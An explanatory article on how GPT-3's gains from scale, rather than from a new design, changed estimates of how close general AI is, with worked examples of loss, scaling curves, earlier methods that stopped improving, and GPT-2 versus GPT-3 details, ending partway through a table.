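# Scaling and GPT-3: how a larger model, not a new design, changed estimates of how hard general intelligence is

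## What GPT-3 was and what people concluded from it

GPT-3 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3) is a language model that OpenAI announced on 28 May 2020. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It can write by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and nearly the same design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic after seeing a few examples, and that readers had difficulty telling its news articles from human-written ones.

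Because GPT-3 had gained so much from being larger, some readers thought that progress in AI in general, not only in language, might now depend more on computing power than on new ideas. If so, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would be closer than they had thought.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in "I really like chocolate" is one token, then given "I", the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens for models of this family. The model does the same given "I really" and given "I really like".

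Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses this sentence to explain how researchers turn such predictions into a score. They look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens. Suppose a model gave "really" a probability of 0.10, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.05:

- "really": −ln 0.10 = 2.30
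- "like": −ln 0.25 = 1.39
- "chocolate": −ln 0.05 = 3.00
- average: (2.30 + 1.39 + 3.00) / 3 = 2.23

The average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model predicted it with certainty, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. A second model that differs only in giving "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.00. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because earlier words don't always determine the next one. Here, the first three words could be followed by "chocolate" or "skiing".

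Researchers often report a model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next. It is 9.3 for the first model above and 7.4 for the second. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard collection of English text, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

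### Parameters, pretraining and compute

The parameters determine the probabilities the model outputs for a given text. They start as random numbers, and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets them. A training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the loss, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower it, and moves every parameter a small step that way. Then it takes the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer, so much of the internet can serve as training material.

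Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. "Scale" means parameters, training data and training compute taken together. The three usually rise together, but a claim that holds for one may not hold for the others.

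Both GPT models are transformers, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first converts each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Within each layer, attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so that the list for a pronoun can include information from the name it refers to. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at each position to compute probabilities for the next token. Unlike older recurrent networks, which had to process text one token at a time, a transformer can process all positions at once during training, which suits modern chips well. Engineers can make a transformer larger by adding layers or lengthening the lists, without changing its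 basic design.

GPT-3 drew most attention for the way it took on new tasks. Until then, engineers had usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, which changed its parameters. With GPT-3, a user could put an instruction and some examples, typically ten to a hundred, into the prompt, and the model continued the pattern with its parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems. It remained weak at other tasks, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

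### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Critics said before GPT-3, and have said many times since, that larger language models bring diminishing returns. They may mean that performance reaches a plateau, where more input brings no improvement, or that it follows a steady curve, where each further gain is possible but requires a multiple of the input needed for the last one. The invented figures below show how much the two differ.

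| Training compute (units) | Loss, plateau | Loss, steady curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.42 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.40 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.40 | 2.62 |

In the plateau column, the last 9,000 units of compute do not lower the loss, so a sensible funder would stop. In the other column, each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining loss. A unit spent in the final step lowers the loss by less than a thousandth as much as a unit spent in the first. But the next tenfold increase can be expected to work about as well as the last one, and whether it is worth funding depends on the value of the lower loss. The two columns are identical in the first two rows, so anyone who has compared only two models cannot tell which pattern applies.

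Real language models have roughly followed the right-hand column. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of the parameter count, with enough data, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Loss falls even more slowly with training compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from their formula that halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, and calls this "poor but predictable scaling". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the same relation more optimistically in *Three Observations* (February 2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

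The same models can also plateau if only the parameters or only the data increase. Kaplan and colleagues report that performance then enters "a regime of diminishing returns". A plateau may therefore mean that the method has reached its limit, or only that the experimenters increased the wrong one.

Nor does a steady curve have to stay steady. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, is

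L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is the input (parameters, data or compute), L∞ is a floor below which the loss cannot go, A is a constant and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Far above the floor the curve looks steady; close to it, further input buys almost nothing and the curve is a plateau for any practical purpose. The text treats the formula as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, so a good fit over one range is no guarantee about the next. A plateau also needs a test, since scores are noisy. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) places it at the budget beyond which more input no longer yields a statistically significant improvement. The input there is the amount of text an AI agent may work through while doing a task, not training compute, but the definition carries over.

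LAMBADA is a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. In early 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, a group of critics noted that doubling model size, from about 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had improved the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". But the small gain from one doubling was poor grounds for expecting little from further doublings, because it fit a steady curve as well as a plateau. Going from 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion takes about 3.4 doublings, which at 1.5 points each would add about 5 points. Brown and colleagues reported a gain of 8 points when GPT-3 saw no examples, and of 18 when they put examples in the prompt. This comparison is rough, since the models differed in more than size.

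How steep a curve looks also depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a task of many steps in which a single error means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the longest task it completes half the time has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 690 at 99.9%. Accuracy per step rises by nine points and then by less than one, but each gain makes the task length about ten times greater. The formula is an idealisation, and in their experiments accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Larger models still kept going for markedly more steps, even where nearly all the models got the first step right.

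### What readers made of it

*Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020) had collected short reactions from nine contributors by the end of July 2020. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, wrote that GPT-3 "contains no major new technology" and yet showed hints of general intelligence. He thought it suggested a possible "mindless path" to AGI, in which a system that only analyses the statistics of language gains general abilities because it needs them to predict well. He still thought human-level AGI was probably decades away, "but the timelines are shortening". Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, described the model as an experiment in scaling up algorithms from the past few years.

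In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan gave earlier dates for AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) of economically valuable work. In 2015, Irpan had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. Irpan now moved those dates to 2035 and 2045 and left the 90% date at 2070, though the exact years came from "a gut feeling". Irpan had also once guessed that computing power and better algorithms would contribute equally to reaching AGI, but now expected computing power to contribute 65% and algorithms 35%. Large transformers had kept improving over a hundredfold increase in parameters, so Irpan thought it would not be strange if they did so over another hundredfold, but noted that the published scaling formulas began to contradict one another not far beyond GPT-3's size. GPT-3 was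 only one cause of the revision, which Irpan had made before the public started experimenting with the model. Other causes included better research tools and progress in learning from unlabelled data.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later summarized what GPT-3 had changed in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced. Karpathy recalled that around 2011 the field lacked ideas, and a computer ten times bigger would have been little use. He said the GPT-3 paper showed that the situation had reversed: "Better algorithms become a bonus, not a necessity for progress in AGI." He added that this might not hold forever. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, went further and took GPT-3 as support for the view that simple networks become generally intelligent when trained at large enough scale.

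The field did not change its mind all at once. Altman himself called the excitement overstated. In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" those fears. Jones had also assumed that a drastic personal reaction to GPT-3 was typical, when it was an outlier.

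### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the reasoning that these readers shared in whole or in part runs as follows.

1. GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size.
2. The gains were large, and they followed a trend that held across models of many sizes.
3. The trend would continue in models larger than GPT-3.
4. Points further along the trend would include general intelligence.
5. AGI therefore needs fewer new ideas than most researchers had believed.

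The claim that GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size can be checked against the engineering record of each network's design, training text and length of training. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more direct evidence than a comparison of the two finished models. For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, which separates the effect of more parameters from that of more data.

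Loss curves show whether the gains from scaling were regular, and task scores show whether a user would notice them. Both matter because loss could fall smoothly while a new ability appeared suddenly or not at all.

In 2020, readers could judge whether the scaling trend would continue only from the length and regularity of the curve so far and from estimates of how much money, hardware and text remained to extend it. Models built since then test this directly. In interpreting their results, it is most important to distinguish a plateau from a steady curve, because further scaling can become unaffordable even if the curve continues exactly as predicted.

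No particular loss is known to correspond to general intelligence. Predicting AGI from the trend requires evidence connecting prediction error to abilities, and some view of what general intelligence needs that text prediction might never provide. Chalmers mentioned perception and action as likely limits, but said that combining a language model with other mechanisms might overcome them.

The conclusion that general intelligence needs fewer new ideas than expected depends on what researchers believed beforehand and on how much of the later improvement came from better methods rather than greater scale. According to Forethought, most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking to changes in architecture for progress. Needing fewer ideas also does not by itself mean that general intelligence will arrive sooner. Irpan reached that further conclusion by adding the premise that worldwide consumer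 demand pushes hardware forward more strongly than a research community of limited size can push ideas. The evidence relevant to that premise is the price and supply of chips rather than the behaviour of language models.

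## Why earlier AI methods stopped improving with more computing power

Before 2020, experience supported the researchers who expected progress to come from new ideas, because running the same program on a bigger computer usually helped little. The reasons differed from one method to the next. But the evidence was more mixed than it seemed, since several older methods were still improving when most researchers moved on.

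### Hand-written rules

In the 1970s, many AI researchers tried to write down what experts know. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives the example of a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Its developers asked doctors how they recognised an infection and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words.

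A faster computer runs a rule-based diagnosis program in less time but reaches the same diagnosis. Improving the diagnosis takes an expert's time, because someone has to add a rule and check it against the existing ones. For example, a rule that counts fever as a sign of infection may need an exception once another rule deals with patients who have just had surgery. A set of 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs that might conflict, and one more rule adds another 500 pairs. Each addition therefore tends to take more skilled labour than the last, and skilled labour does not get cheaper as chips do.

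### Game-tree search

A chess program can put a faster computer to use directly, by looking further ahead. It tries each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on, which produces a tree of possible games. If a player has b legal moves on average (the branching factor), then looking d moves ahead means examining about b^d positions. In chess b is about 35. Counting each player's turn as one move, the cost grows like this:

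| Moves ahead | Positions | Time at a million positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |

A computer ten times faster can search about 0.65 of a move deeper (ln 10 / ln 35). Skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move at best doubles the depth reached with the same computation, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with depth.

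Even so, chess programs kept getting better. If computing gets cheaper by a constant factor every few years, a program can search deeper at a steady pace, even though each further move takes many times more computation than the one before. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) recalls that the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to build in a human understanding of the game. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a computer ten times faster can search only about 0.4 of a move deeper. Go programs succeeded 20 years later, and they needed learning as well as search. By playing against themselves, they learned to estimate from a position who was likely to win, so they did not have to search to the end of the game.

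Search did not carry over easily to problems outside games, so more computing power made a chess program better only at chess. Search needs exact rules for what each action leads to and a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Writing has neither, and its branching factor is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations.

### Counting word sequences

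For decades the standard language model was the n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. Suppose "cup of" appears 1,000 times in the text, and "tea" comes next 300 times. A trigram model (n = 3) then gives "tea" a probability of 0.30 after "cup of". Training is little more than counting, so extra computing power helps mainly by allowing counts of more text or longer sequences.

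As word sequences get longer, the number of possible sequences soon exceeds what any collection of text could contain. *using google as language model* (2006), a post on a research blog, puts the number of distinct English words at roughly 100,000, which allows 10 billion two-word sequences and 10¹⁵ three-word sequences. A text of a trillion words can contain at most a trillion different sequences of any given length, because each must start at a different position in the text.

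| Words in sequence | Possible sequences | Largest share that a trillion words can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | all |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10 trillion |

Most of these sequences are gibberish that nobody will write, so the table overstates the difficulty. A fairer measure is how often ordinary text contains a sequence that was absent from the model's training data. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) cites a study in which researchers collected every trigram in 38 million words of newspaper articles. A third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source were not in that collection. Most of the trigrams they had collected occurred only once, too seldom to give a reliable probability. When a trigram is missing, the model has to fall back on the last word alone or on the overall frequency of the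 next word, so it loses the context that the longer sequence would have provided.

An n-gram model also cannot transfer what it learns from one sequence to a similar one. However often "feed the cat" appears in its training data, the model gets no better at predicting "kitten" after "feed the". And it predicts each word from only the few words before it. In "the keys to the old wooden cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", but even a five-word model predicts the verb from only "the old wooden cabinet".

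With n fixed, such a model reaches a plateau. Once a two-word model has good counts for all the common pairs of words, more text improves it little. Rosenfeld reported an informal estimate from IBM that two-word models stop improving within several hundred million words and three-word models within a few billion. Some fields already had that much text in 2000, and Rosenfeld wrote that the models then in use were unlikely to improve significantly even if online text kept growing exponentially.

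Spending the extra computing power on a more complex statistical method did not help much either. One group trained a decision tree, which predicts the next word from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the previous 20 words. Training took many months, and the tree's perplexity was 4% lower than a trigram model's. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, even a 5% reduction usually makes no practical difference. Rosenfeld proposed to build more linguistic knowledge into the models, or, in a phrase borrowed from the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, to "put language back into language modeling".

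### Recurrent networks

Unlike n-gram models, neural networks can generalise. They represent each word by a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists, so text about cats also improves predictions about kittens. The most successful neural language model before the transformer was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory, also a list of numbers, after each one. In principle, the memory can hold information from any earlier point in the text.

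For their paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared the loss at each position. The LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters near the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to use, but fell behind further in. The transformers' predictions kept improving as the passage went on, and larger transformers gained more from the earlier text than smaller ones. The LSTMs had a worse overall loss because it is averaged over all positions, most of which are far from the start.

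The LSTM's fixed-size memory is a likely cause. An LSTM with a memory of 2,000 numbers still has only 2,000 after a thousand tokens, so it must overwrite or blur old information to make room for new. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, and attention can access the relevant list directly. Long-range connections are also harder for an LSTM to learn. If a word matters 500 tokens later, training has to pass a correction back through 500 memory updates, and the correction tends to fade on the way. *xLSTM*, a paper presenting a later redesign of the LSTM, describes the limited storage and notes that the original design did particularly badly at predicting rare tokens.

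Training an LSTM is hard to speed up because each update of its memory depends on the result of the previous one. A passage of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. In a transformer, only the layers have to be computed in order, and the largest GPT-2 model had 48 of them. Training an LSTM on many passages at the same time keeps more processors busy, but Kaplan and colleagues found that adding more text to each batch brings diminishing returns beyond a certain batch size, which was 1 to 2 million tokens late in training for their largest transformers.

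The two weaknesses made LSTMs a poor basis for a system like GPT-3. Slow training limits how large a model researchers can train in a reasonable time. In-context learning depends on using examples that may appear hundreds of tokens earlier in the prompt, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weakest at using context that far back. They did not test in-context learning in LSTMs, so the second point is an inference from the loss.

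### Simple methods that kept improving

Some researchers had tried giving earlier methods far more data, often with encouraging results, so it is too simple to say that those methods levelled off and transformers did not.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied how to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". The two Microsoft researchers wanted a better grammar checker, and they first tested the effect of more data instead of starting with new algorithms or more sophisticated inputs. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and tested them on text from a newspaper that was not in the training data. None of the four methods was close to levelling off at a million words, the usual training size. On average over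 ten sets of confusable words, accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text.

Some conclusions drawn from small collections of text were wrong for large ones. Letting several methods vote improved accuracy when there was little training text, but it barely helped beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers put less effort into comparing methods on small collections and more into building large ones.

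The task suited this approach because, like next-token prediction, it needed no human labelling. In well-edited text, the word the writer used is the right answer. When Banko and Brill instead started from a million labelled words and let the program label the rest, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it reached 98.8%.

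N-gram models also had more room to improve than the estimates of 2000 suggested. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Google researchers Franz and Brants (2006) wrote that such models had usually been trained on a few billion words at most, and that they had found "there's no data like more data". A year later, in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) described a system that could train on up to 2 trillion tokens and introduced Stupid Backoff, a crude way of handling unseen sequences. The more text they used, the closer it came to the best careful method, so more data partly made up for a worse algorithm. In a paper on translation, Schwenk (2008) wrote that Google's entries in an official evaluation had "powerfully demonstrated" the effect of doubling the size of the language model. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) counted sequences of up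 to five words in 975 billion tokens of web text and still improved translation quality by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations.

The IBM estimate was for two- and three-word models, so gains from longer sequences do not contradict it. They show that a plateau at one setting was a poor guide to the whole method. But n-gram models needed huge tables to achieve these gains. The largest of Google's models in 2007 stored up to 300 billion n-grams, more entries than GPT-3 has parameters, and nobody reported that it could answer questions or do arithmetic from examples in a prompt. A stored count is different from a neural network's parameter, but the comparison is a reason not to treat size alone as the explanation of GPT-3.

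The broadest evidence came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that took about 50 years of processor time. The team trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the available data, choosing the best model size for each amount. In every field, error fell as a power of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data removed about the same percentage of the error. For word-level language models, the loss fell by about 4.4% per doubling.

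The language models were LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, not transformers. These two designs differ considerably in internal structure, yet they improved at almost the same rate. A better design reduced the loss at every dataset size but didn't speed up improvement with more data. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, had the same effect in character-level models. Adam reduced the loss by about 5% compared with the simpler alternative, but the rate of improvement was nearly identical.

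Recurrent networks did well in the Baidu study but fell behind in the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, probably partly because the two groups used different kinds of text. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used the Billion Word Dataset, which consists of separate sentences in shuffled order. A model reading a single sentence has little earlier text to draw on, so a weak memory for distant tokens does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages, where earlier text can help for hundreds of tokens.

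The Baidu experiments also show how a researcher could have missed the trend by adding data only to a small model. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. When the largest language models began to fall short of the trend, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of bad settings. Increasing the batch size and the size of each training step usually closed much of the gap.

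### Whether only transformers scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that these cases belong to a pattern going back 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps in the short run. Later the program stops improving, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use far more computation, through search or learning. Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency, in which statistical models that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, too, deep learning replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

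If Sutton is right, GPT-3 repeated an earlier pattern. But his essay lists successful methods and leaves out general methods that used a lot of computation and gained little from it, such as the decision trees that took months to train. N-gram models contained almost no knowledge of language and still levelled off at a fixed sequence length. The successful methods also had some built-in assumptions. Image networks use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in a picture, and this works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton's examples are good evidence against relying on hand-coded knowledge, but much weaker evidence about which general methods will improve with more computing power.

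*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a 2026 essay, argues that the training objective, data, architecture, optimizer and engineering must all work before added scale helps. A serious fault in any of them can make a larger model disappoint. This would explain why the field did not discover scaling earlier, although anyone could try a bigger model. The author describes much of the essay as a practitioner's intuition, and the evidence for some of its details is mixed. For example, it claims that scaling only really became possible with the Adam optimizer, but in the Baidu experiments the simpler optimizer followed nearly the same curve as Adam, at least on models far smaller than GPT-3.

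The most direct test of whether scaling requires a transformer is to improve the LSTM and try again. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM that has a larger memory and drops the step-by-step dependence that prevents parallel training. They compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. At equal training compute, the redesigned network had lower loss throughout the range. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples that part of the work, while a recurrent network's work only doubles. The recurrent network can therefore be larger for the same amount of compute. The best models of both designs at each level of compute lay close to a single line relating size to loss.

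Several of these researchers work at NXAI, the company that hosts the project's code, and their transformers followed a 2023 design. The largest run used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Lower average loss also does not show whether a recurrent network can retrieve an exact detail from a long text as well as a transformer can. Despite these limits, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only transformers scale.

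In 2020 the transformer was the established design that could both use long passages of text and keep thousands of processors busy during training. The standard LSTM could do neither well. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* suggests that the transformer may be the first of a whole class of designs with these properties. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 may have needed no new architecture, but both models relied on one introduced only in 2017. GPT-3 is therefore evidence that ideas matter little only if the invention of the transformer is left out.

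### Expectations just before GPT-3

Karpathy recalls that in 2011 a computer ten times larger would have been of no obvious use, which fits most of this history. A rule-based program would have gained nothing from it, and an n-gram model would have gained only a little without more text. But he was looking back many years later, and his account describes what researchers could see at the time better than what was possible. Banko and Brill had published their curves in 2001, and in 2012 the image recognition network AlexNet showed how much a neural network could gain from more data and computing power.

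By early 2020 the case for scale was much stronger, but even sympathetic readers had doubts. Gwern, who later became one of the best-known advocates of the scaling hypothesis, admitted having thought that the scaling curves had "started to bend", because recent language models such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG were several times larger than GPT-2 but did not seem to have gained enough from the extra size. Gwern had read the papers on scaling laws and still expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify making models larger.

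A curve fitted to those models would have been unreliable, because different teams had trained them on different texts, with different objectives and for different lengths of time. A disappointing result could come from any of these differences and not from size. The models that Kaplan and colleagues had trained under controlled conditions followed a much cleaner trend, but the largest had only 1.5 billion parameters. A reader in early 2020 had to extend that trend more than a hundredfold to predict how a model with 175 billion parameters would do.

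## What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3

Brown and colleagues state that GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 except for one change to attention. The GPT-2 figures below come from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2. Width is how many numbers represent each token, and context length is the most text the model can take into account at once.

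| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.54 billion | 175 billion | 113 |
| Layers | 48 | 96 | 2 |
| Width | 1,600 | 12,288 | 7.7 |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 2 |
| Batch size | 512 passages (about 0.5 million tokens) | 3.2 million tokens | 6 |
| Training tokens | not reported | 300 billion | – |
| Training compute | not reported | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | – |
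| Data | WebText: pages linked from Reddit | filtered Common Crawl, a larger WebText, books, Wikipedia | – |

Most of GPT-3's extra parameters come from its greater width. Each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, a third in attention and the rest in the small network that processes each position. That is 31 million per layer in GPT-2 and 1.8 billion in GPT-3, so one layer of GPT-3 has more parameters than all of GPT-2. Multiplying by the number of layers gives 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 174 billion for GPT-3, close to the published totals. Most of the remainder is the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

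### Changes other than size

In GPT-2, every layer lets each position draw on all earlier positions in the passage. GPT-3 alternates such layers with sparse attention layers, in which each position can draw only on a band of nearby ones. This reduced total compute only slightly. Full attention over 2,048 tokens compares about 2.1 million pairs of positions, and a band of, say, 256 tokens would reduce that to about 0.5 million, but Brown and colleagues put attention at typically less than 10% of the total compute for models like these. Sparse attention also only removes connections, so it is unlikely to be the source of new abilities.

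The longer context mattered more for how people used the model, because it roughly doubled the number of worked examples that fit in a prompt.

The training text changed most. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for votes from other users. This produced 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, or about 10 billion tokens at four bytes per token. Training GPT-3 on that collection alone would have taken about 30 passes through it. OpenAI therefore turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that it had avoided for GPT-2 because of the archive's poor quality.

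To improve the quality of the Common Crawl data, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier scored each page, and the team kept pages with a probability that rose steeply with the score. By the published formula, a page that scored 1 was always kept, while the chance was 42% for a score of 0.9, about 3% for 0.5, and only 1 in 500 for 0. Filtering cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. The team also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by about 10% on average.

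OpenAI then added better sources and used them more heavily than their size alone would warrant. The enlarged WebText held about 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the training text. OpenAI trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues describe this as accepting a little overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the repeated text, in exchange for higher-quality training data.

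Some of these choices make it harder to credit GPT-3's improvements to size. Radford and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training data, leaving only about 10 MB of French. OpenAI deliberately let more foreign text into GPT-3's, so the larger network isn't the only reason for its better translation scores. The same is true of general knowledge, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text but included it in GPT-3's.

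### Compute and engineering

Brown and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. They counted six operations per parameter per token and used the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion; rounding the count to 175 billion gives 3.15 × 10²³. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need almost ten years for this. By their estimates, GPT-3 used nearly ten times the training compute of Google's largest T5 model, which had 11 billion parameters.

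OpenAI used the compute to train an unusually large model on relatively little text. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, because RoBERTa-Large processed nearly seven times as many tokens in training. The choice followed the analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which later work revised in favour of more text.

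The first practical difficulty was memory. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, and the V100 chips that OpenAI used held at most 32 GB. Training also has to store a correction for each parameter and two running averages for the Adam optimizer, which brings the total to at least 1.4 TB, or the memory of 44 chips. The team split the layers among chips, and also split the individual matrix multiplications within layers. Chips that share a multiplication must keep exchanging results, and they sit idle if the data arrives late. OpenAI therefore divided the model to limit this traffic, and chose the model's exact dimensions partly to spread the work evenly.

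Training also had to remain stable. Larger models generally need a lower learning rate, which scales each correction to the model, and GPT-3's was a tenth of the rate used for the smallest model in the series. The team raised the rate gradually over the first 375 million tokens, then lowered it over most of the run. It also increased the batch size from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million and capped the size of the correction from any one batch.

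The paper lists 31 authors and credits seven people with building the large models and the software that trained them, six with tuning the computing clusters, and one with writing fast low-level code for the chips. The team also tried to delete passages from the training data that appeared in its test sets, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time the researchers found the bug, retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap and dropped several tests.

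GPT-3's network can fairly be described as a bigger GPT-2, but that description leaves out the work of training it. Specifying a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 would have been easy in 2019. Training it took a large budget and skills that few organisations had, and some of the methods, such as ways to split a model across chips, were recent research.

### Eight models with one recipe

Comparing GPT-2 directly with GPT-3 gives weak evidence about the effect of size, because so much else changed at once. The eight models of different sizes that OpenAI trained for the GPT-3 paper give better evidence. All eight used the same mix of training text, context length and alternating attention, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens.

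| Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
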